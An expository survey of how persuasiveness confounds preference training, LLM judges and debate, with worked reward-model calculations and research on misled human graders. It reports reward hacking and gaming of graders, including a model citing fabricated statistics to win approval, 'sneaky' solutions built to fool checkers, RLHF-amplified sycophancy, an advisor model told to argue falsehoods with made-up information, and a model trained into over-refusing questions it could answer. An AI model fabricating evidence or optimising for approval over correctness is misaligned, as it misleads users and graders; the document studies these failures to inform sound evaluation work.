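# Persuasiveness as a confound in preference training, AI-assisted evaluation and debate

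## How a grader's verdict becomes a training signal

In preference training methods, graders (people or other models) compare or score a language model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the graders approved. Developers use these methods mostly where no program can check an answer, as with advice, summaries or explanations. Because graders can reward only what convinces them, they can end up rewarding answers that are convincing but wrong.

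*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model answering a question about a long article on open-access journals, which are free to read. The question was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The model chose the second answer, which was wrong, and supported it with fabricated quotations from the article, including a named economic study and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. The evaluator, who had the article and three minutes to decide, accepted the answer with the comment "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

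That evaluator judged the answer on its own, but in most preference training the grader sees two answers side by side. Suppose the other answer had been correct but one line long, with no figures. A hurried grader could easily prefer the one with the statistics. The training data would then gain an entry containing the question, a "chosen" text and a "rejected" text, but not the grader's reason for choosing.

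### From answers to an updated model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Before the preference training, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.

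The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but each pair records only which answer ranked higher. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

Next, the team trained a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It rests on an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

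P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. The language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its basic form the algorithm tries to maximise

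r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the answer. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its size. The charge keeps the policy from running off into gibberish that happens to score well. It does not depend on whether the drift leads towards better facts or towards better salesmanship.

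Suppose graders behave as if correctness were worth 1 point and a set of impressive citations 1.5 points. A wrong answer with citations then beats a correct answer without them 62% of the time, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A reward model that fits these graders perfectly will assign the same points. Training then pushes the policy to give correct answers with impressive citations where it can, but on a question it cannot answer, it can still earn 1.5 points for the citations. The incentive for unsupported persuasion is therefore strongest on the questions the policy is least able to answer, and a reward model that fitted the graders more closely would not remove it.

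Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure with a language model as the grader. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Human data still has some bias, though. If most people lean towards the answer with statistics in it, adding more graders will not cancel the error.

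Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves no grader to persuade. A program checks whether the final number matches the answer key or whether the code passes its tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is only an approximation with errors that a policy can find and exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describes verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF because they capture only a narrow notion of quality.

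Developers have tried to extend the idea with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an LLM judge checks a response against. Lambert reprints one for a request to plan a museum exhibition. Some items can almost be checked by counting, such as exactly five artefacts. Others ask for engaging language or a sense of intrigue, which makes the reward depend on the judge's impressions again.

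Researchers also study judges who hear models argue. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and no opponent replies. In debate, two models argue against each other and the judge decides between them. In debate training, that verdict is the models' reward. Researchers hope that an opponent will point out errors that the judge alone would miss.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

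Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the people who check its results. They distinguish three rewards that people commonly treat as one when they talk about "human feedback."

The oracle reward measures what the developers want, which here is correctness by a standard independent of the grader. For questions about a long text, the standard might be an answer key that several careful readers agreed on without a time limit. For code, it might be a full test suite. The human verdict is what a real evaluator decides with limited time and attention. The third reward is the proxy, an automatic score that developers use in training because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. In RLHF, the reward model produces this score.

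The gap between the oracle and the human verdict arises while the grader is reading. People under time pressure take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Instructions can also widen the gap. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The contractors also had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user meant.

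Human verdicts still have some value. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT invented information in about 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates also depend on human judgment, but the contractors who made the judgments had the source text in front of them, which is about as favourable as conditions get for a human grader.

A reward model starts to diverge from the human verdicts it stands in for when it has to generalise from a limited set of choices. Ouyang and colleagues measured this by training reward models on some contractors' choices and testing them on others'. The models predicted the unseen contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors whose choices they had trained on. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models did nearly as well as another person would have. But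 graders who share a weakness will agree with each other about it, so agreement is no evidence of correctness. The test pairs also came from ordinary answers, while training pushes a policy towards unusual answers that score high.

The policy then raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form says, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A model that has hacked its reward also scores better on new examples, but its score no longer reliably reflects how well it meets the goal.

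Which gap the policy exploits makes a large practical difference. If it exploits only the proxy, the results often look bad to a human reader. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored well on an automatic word-overlap measure even though its summaries were barely readable. A developer who spot-checks a few of those summaries will notice the problem. If the policy exploits weaknesses that the proxy inherited from people, spot-checking may not help, because the developer can have the same weaknesses.

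A common statistical safeguard, comparing reward models trained on separate data, also misses mistakes that graders make consistently. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The comparison can expose quirks of a single reward model, but a consistent grading mistake appears in both halves of the data, so both reward models learn it.

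### What counts as a confound

Persuasiveness is how much a text raises the chance that the grader approves the answer (accepts or prefers it), whether or not the answer is correct. A sound proof should persuade, so whether persuasiveness is a problem depends on its source. One source is argument quality, the degree to which the stated reasons are true, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Another is polish, which covers features that raise the chance of approval without bearing on correctness, such as needless length, a confident tone or heavy formatting.

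A confound here is a feature of an answer that affects the verdict for reasons other than correctness. This usage is looser than in epidemiology, where a confounder must influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. In principle, one can test for a confound by holding correctness fixed, changing the feature and checking whether the verdict changes. If a wrong answer about open-access journals wins more approval with invented statistics than without them, the statistics are a confound.

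They are false reasons that look like good ones, so stripping out bullet points and confident adverbs would not remove them. The evaluator was reasonably impressed, because in texts that people write in good faith, an exact figure with a source often does go with care and knowledge. Training can break that link, because a policy can learn to produce the figure without the care.

Research on argumentation has a similar distinction. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, drew older theories together into a single taxonomy, which *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes as the most commonly adopted one. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. It is rhetorically effective if it persuades its audience. (A third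 dimension, reasonableness, concerns whether it helps to settle the dispute, for instance by answering objections that one could expect.)

Cogency is close to argument quality, but it requires premises to be "acceptable", meaning rationally worthy of belief, rather than true. The theorists chose this weaker standard because truth is often unclear. A plausible invented statistic might meet it for a reader who has no time to look the statistic up. A standard used for training has to reject that statistic, so argument quality as defined above requires truth.

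Wachsmuth and colleagues had three expert annotators score 304 short arguments from online debate sites, and the ratings of cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. This gives some reason to expect that rewarding persuasive arguments will mostly reward good reasoning, but the evidence is limited. The annotators estimated effectiveness themselves, and nobody measured whether readers changed their minds. An annotator who liked an argument may also have rated it higher on both scales. Most importantly, people on debate sites wrote the arguments, and no training process had selected them for winning a grader's approval. Under Goodhart's law, the correlation may weaken once training does select for that approval.

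Clarity is hard to classify. Wachsmuth and colleagues place it under effectiveness, but they also call it a prerequisite of logical persuasion, because vague language can hide a fallacy. Clarity also makes a writer seem more credible because it is a sign of skill. In their data, it correlated about equally with cogency (0.41) and effectiveness (0.35). A developer who penalised everything that makes an answer pleasant to read would therefore remove some of what lets a grader catch mistakes.

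One way to tell the two effects apart is to look at wrong answers. Polish should raise approval of right and wrong answers alike, while clarity that helps with checking should raise approval of right answers and lower it for wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to run this test rather than rely on appearances. It describes a model trained in two roles, both aimed at getting a small checking model to accept its solutions. In the "helpful" role it wrote correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it wrote incorrect ones. As training went on, people working under time limits became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky ones.

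Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, can also raise approval. A sycophantic answer would change if the user held the opposite view, whereas a fabricated statistic can sway even a grader who has no view. An assertive tone can be enough to trigger sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how models respond when a user disputes their answer, and found that a casually assertive rebuttal was the most effective style. It persuaded the models 84.5% of the time, but its rate of correcting their mistakes, 17.1%, was one of the lowest. In preference training, sycophancy and persuasiveness overlap when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers, because agreeing with that person is then another way to win approval. Lambert lists whether to separate the two roles among the open questions in collecting preference data.

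If misleading answers win more often, training makes them more common, whether or not anyone or anything aims to mislead. Deliberate deception requires such an aim, but the confound does not. Wen and colleagues also distinguish intended from unintended misleading, but they are referring to the developers' intentions. In earlier experiments, researchers prompted or trained models to mislead on purpose, whereas ordinary RLHF gives no such instruction. A grader's approval of a wrong answer does not settle the separate question of whether a model trained in the ordinary way could develop its own aim to mislead.

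## When rewarding persuasive answers lowers correctness

If the most persuasive answers are mostly right, a policy that learns to persuade will also be right more often. The effect of rewarding persuasiveness depends on how polish correlates with correctness in the answers the policy produces, and a small calculation shows when it starts to lower correctness.

Suppose the grader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters, and the reward has two parts:

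r = a × correctness + b × polish

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Polish is 0 for a plain answer, and a and b are the weights the grader gives to each part. With a = b = 1, a plain correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer with polish 2 scores 2. With that one-point lead, the wrong answer wins about 73% of the time. (In a debate, the arguments on both sides would add polish of their own.)

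### Selecting the answers that score highest

A developer can optimise against a grader without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping the high scorers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and polish follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for right and wrong answers alike. A correct answer that scores 1 must have polish 0, while a wrong answer that scores 1 must have polish 1. The normal curve has a height of 0.399 at 0 and 0.242 at 1, so among answers scoring 1 the correct share is

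(0.3 × 0.399) / (0.3 × 0.399 + 0.7 × 0.242) ≈ 41%

To score 3, a correct answer needs polish 2 (height 0.054) and a wrong one needs polish 3 (height 0.0044):

(0.3 × 0.054) / (0.3 × 0.054 + 0.7 × 0.0044) ≈ 84%

Selection greatly improves correctness here, even though one unit of polish adds as much to the score as being correct. A wrong answer needs more polish than a correct one to reach the same score, and extreme polish is rare.

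Now suppose wrong answers average 2 units more polish than correct ones, perhaps because the model fills gaps in its knowledge with invented figures. A wrong answer that scores 3 still has polish 3, but that is now only one unit above the average for wrong answers, where the curve has a height of 0.242:

(0.3 × 0.054) / (0.3 × 0.054 + 0.7 × 0.242) ≈ 9%

Among answers scoring 1, 41% are still correct. A developer who raises the required score from 1 to 3 therefore gets far worse answers, even though the grader is the same.

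In this example, selection stops helping when wrong answers have one more unit of polish than correct ones. In general, it stops helping when that surplus, multiplied by b, equals a. Polish therefore does the most harm where wrong answers are easier to polish than correct ones. This is plausible on hard questions, because someone answering honestly may have to admit that the evidence is thin, while someone inventing an answer can also invent evidence for it.

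Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general rule. Light optimisation makes a trait more common if the starting model's answers with that trait earn a higher average reward than its answers without it. They studied agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then tried best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As n grew, the same reward model made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

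In a small experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment found that selecting answers by a judge's score can raise or lower correctness. The group sampled up to 20 solutions per question from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected the one that a weaker judge model scored highest. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but on programming questions from LiveCodeBench it fell while the judge's scores rose. The experiment used only 28 questions in three domains, so it shows that both outcomes occur but gives little idea of how often.

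### Why quality can rise first and fall later

Comparing averages is a safe guide only under light optimisation. Under heavier optimisation, a few bad answers with very high scores can dominate the output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two each appear 49% of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64, just above the best answer's 0.62. The reward looks sound in ordinary samples because the third answer is rare.

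With best-of-n selection, average acceptability rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four, because selection mostly removes the mediocre answer. With 35 draws, the rare bad answer appears in about half of all batches and is selected whenever it appears, lowering the average to 0.65. With 100 draws, the average is 0.47.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same kind of curve with real language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human graders. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence (the average drift from the starting model, in the units of the drift charge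 in RLHF), the gold score fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is normal and independent of true quality, each point of proxy reward brings a fixed fraction of a point in true quality, namely Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). Such noise shrinks the gains but cannot reverse them, much as in the first worked example. Their experiment is also limited as evidence about persuasion. The gold model was itself trained on contractors' preferences, so any bias toward polish that it picked up from them counted as quality. The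 fall therefore measures a loss of approval, and correctness could have started falling earlier.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

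### What a penalty for drift can prevent

The KL penalty in RLHF, which penalizes drift from the starting policy, limits how far a bad reward can move the policy. In theory, the optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the odds of a correct answer in the first worked example go from 0.3/0.7 to (0.3/0.7) × e, which raises the correct share from 30% to 54%. In the second example they go to (0.3/0.7) × e^(−1), and the share falls to 14%. A larger β would make both changes smaller but would not change their direction.

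The KL penalty gives hardly any protection against some kinds of reward error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in a million mistakenly gets a reward of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10. This increases its KL divergence by only about 0.006, because 99.9% of its answers stay as they were. The policy then has a very high reward but is no more useful than before.

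Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, so they suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality. The second worked example has such errors, since its polish is normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, but wrong answers have more of it.

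In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They showed that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, pushing up the measure keeps raising the goal, whatever the covariance between the two. The second example doesn't meet that condition, because correctness has a variance of 0.21 and polish has a variance of 1.84. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that optimisation drives the goal to its minimum in a heavy-tailed case where large errors tend to go with low quality.

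The gain from preference training grows slowly as data is added. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the divergence go much beyond log M risks overoptimisation. Under this formula, when data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, such as from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. They tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, so the gain they measured is again a gain in approval.

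### What reinforcement learning adds

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already gives. When polish averages 0, about one answer in 32,000 has a polish of 4 or more. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can raise the polish of every answer.

If the grader in the first worked example accepts any answer scoring above 2, it initially accepts 16% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, or 6% of all answers. If training then adds 4 units of polish to every answer, the grader accepts 99.9% of correct answers and 97.7% of wrong ones. Approval rises from 6% to 98%, while the share of answers that are correct stays at 30%.

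A policy may learn to be persuasive rather than correct simply because polish is easier to learn than the task. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models. In the simplest version of their setting, training raises an answer's log-score at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and probability 2%, a persuasive wrong answer has reward 0.7 and probability 40%, and everything else has reward 0. The average reward is then 0.3. The correct answer's log-score rises at a rate of 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, and the persuasive answer's at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, more than eleven times as fast. A test of the reward's rankings would not detect this problem, because the correct answer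 still ranks first. Shang and colleagues prove that a likely answer with a mediocre reward can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that a reward error can help if it gives such an answer a lower reward than it deserves.

Some evidence suggests that preference training favours style. In an experiment described in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), researchers blocked internal features associated with style while training two Gemma models. Both models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, the smaller model's score on a reasoning measure fell from 7.05 to 1.97, apparently because it used the blocked features for more than style.

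Habits that a model learns from a judge's errors can spread to questions the judge never saw. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models learned either to answer factual questions or to abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused 98% of new questions of that kind. The model could still recall the capitals, and answered 94% correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know." This judge was too strict rather than too easily persuaded, but a judge that favours invented figures would also err on many questions, so the habit of inventing them would probably spread in the same way.

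*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for graders that only pass or fail an answer. Training increases correctness if the grader accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones, and decreases it if the reverse is true. Experiments on Python programming with artificial grading errors agreed with this prediction. In the second worked example, a grader with a bar of 2 accepts 16% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so wrong answers would come to dominate. The threshold applies to the grader's error rates at a given moment, but a policy that learns to persuade changes those rates during training.

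An acceptable average can also hide errors concentrated in particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training with test suites that naturally let some faulty programs pass. As the threshold predicts, wrong programs did not become more common on average. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could have predicted.

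### Telling the confound from real improvement

The most direct test compares approval with correctness before and after training, on questions with an answer key that the grader never sees. Zhou (2026) ran this test in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a small Qwen model that learned from its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of its answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

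Approval can rise for a good reason while correctness stays flat. If a grader used to reject many correct answers because they were badly written, clearer writing would lead the grader to accept more of them. This can't fully explain the result of Zhou's experiment, because it could not raise approval above the share of answers that are correct, and approval there was more than four times that share.

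The gap between approval and correctness has two parts:

approval − correctness = (share wrong × false positive rate) − (share correct × false negative rate)

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Before training, the gap in Zhou's experiment was 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04 ≈ 0.51. The two terms can cancel out, so an unreliable grader can have a gap of zero. The gap also cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so even a very lax grader has a small gap when the model is usually right.

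For these reasons, the false positive rate needs a separate test with a fair comparison. Wen and colleagues calculate it only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, an improved model's remaining mistakes would be on harder questions, where graders may be easier to fool. The grader should also stay the same. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, its false positive rate still rose from 65% to 89% on a smaller sample, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In a control run, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed, which points to the judge's verdicts as the cause rather than the training algorithm.

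Another kind of test uses pairs of texts that differ only in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes how to build them. A language model rewrites a response to strengthen one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length and other features about the same. The change in reward estimates the effect of that feature. People also judge the rewritten responses, because a reward model relies too much on jargon only if it rewards jargon more than people do. Regression with style variables can estimate such effects from existing comparisons, but it needs more assumptions.

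RM-Bench tests whether reward models can recognize correct responses when style varies. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each correct and each incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine pairings. In the easy ones the correct response has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the incorrect response has the richer style. A reward model that responds to content should do well on all three. If its accuracy falls to 50% on the hard pairs, style affects its scores about as much as correctness does.

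Pairs like these can reveal only the features that someone thought to vary, and a fabricated quotation is easy to miss because it looks like content. The false positive rate would still reflect the quotation's effect, but it wouldn't show that the quotation was the cause.

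## What makes human graders accept wrong answers

In the scoring model above, the weights a and b describe how much a grader rewards correctness and polish. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what shifts those weights, mostly in people hearing about tuition fees or consumer products. More recent experiments test people on answers and arguments that language models wrote.

### Why people rely on cues

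The best-known account is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the early 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. Petty (2020) places it on a continuum, and people think more when the issue matters to them and they can concentrate. When people think a lot about a message, the arguments themselves change their minds (the "central route"), but when they think little, they go by cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise (the "peripheral route").

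Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of the arguments, the expertise of the source and the personal relevance of the issue in a single experiment. Participants' attitudes mainly followed the quality of the arguments when the issue was relevant to them, and the source's expertise when it wasn't. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Strong arguments mattered more to undergraduates who were involved with the product, and a celebrity endorser mattered more to those who were not.

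Distraction limits people's ability to think rather than their motivation to do so. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook figure, summarises a 1976 experiment about a planned tuition cut. Mildly distracted people agreed with the cut more when the arguments for it were strong and disagreed when they were weak. Argument strength made no difference to highly distracted people. In another experiment, giving people more time to think eliminated the effect of distraction.

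Length can work as a cue to an argument's strength because it is often informative. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) explains that people who have usually seen strong cases made at length may learn the rule that "length implies strength". It cites an experiment in which people who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Fluent and confident writing probably benefits from a similar rule, since people who know a subject often write that way.

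A labeller who compares chatbot answers for pay is often near the low end of Petty's continuum. The answer doesn't affect the labeller's life, payment per item rewards speed, and the subject may be unfamiliar. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that as time, knowledge or motivation falls, length and confidence count for more and the quality of the reasons counts for less. In the scoring model, b rises and a falls, so wrong answers need less extra polish before selection stops improving correctness. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, a third of a unit is enough, down from one unit in the earlier example.

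More careful thinking doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, though. Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong argument as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that this definition is purely empirical. An argument can therefore be strong by their definition and still rest on a false premise, such as the invented statistics about open-access journals.

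### Errors that annotators miss

The most direct evidence about people who label answers comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers hired crowd workers to do the kind of work that produces preference data, but did not train a model on the results.

In the first experiment, one group of workers scored 900 texts for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

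The workers also had trouble separating truth from their overall impression. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but didn't change its accuracy, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors in these answers.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

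| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, although those answers were the least accurate. If every error they marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty assertive answers, compared with 21% of the faulty answers generated without an instruction and 57% of the faulty cautious ones.

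Hosking and colleagues' own ratings cover only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, and they acknowledge that these ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

The workers were instructed to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several types of error.

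Complex language did not mislead the workers as assertiveness did. They found factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The workers missed most errors in both groups, but the gap was no wider for the complex answers. Length raised an answer's score until the text became repetitive.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this does not prove that an assertive tone raises scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

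In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compare answers that had been given deliberate defects. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. On a quick read, a wrong date looks like a correct one, while a missing paragraph or a grammatical mistake is obvious.

Wu and Aji then had graders score each dimension separately, so that good style could not make up for poor accuracy in a single verdict. This significantly improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The workers may not have improved because they judge accuracy from their overall impression, as the misplaced answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggest. A separate accuracy score would then contain the same mistake, and it also gives workers no new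 way to check a fact.

### Advice that is consistently wrong

Labellers usually read a finished answer, but people who use a chatbot can question it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them in conversation. The participants were students and other adults deciding what they themselves believed, so the results apply more directly to ordinary users than to labellers.

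Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was usually GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and was allowed to make up information.

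The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. In the fifth, every advisor argued against the participant's initial answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

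| Experiment | Participants | Final question | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 123 students | Low confidence | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 128 students | Low confidence | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | 420 students in all of experiment 3 | Confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | as above | Confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
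| 4, feedback, GPT-5 as advisor | 263 adults in all of experiment 4 | High confidence | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, feedback, a person as advisor | as above | High confidence | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% in experiment 3 was not statistically significant. Participants trusted the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they learned it had been wrong. Even then, they often followed its advice. In experiment 1, participants rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its final answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their initial answers.

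Half of the participants in experiment 3 saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. On the final question, where the advisor was always wrong, hints persuaded 17% of participants and conversations persuaded 42%. The conversations therefore led more people to abandon a correct answer they had held with 95% confidence on average.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. A good track record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for the human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who did not know the subject may have explained even correct answers badly.

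### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues also measured the truth advantage, which is how much more an argument for the correct answer persuades people than an equally skilled argument for a wrong one. They pooled conversations in which the advisor's track record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. In the 677 of these where the participant initially disagreed with a language model, the model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

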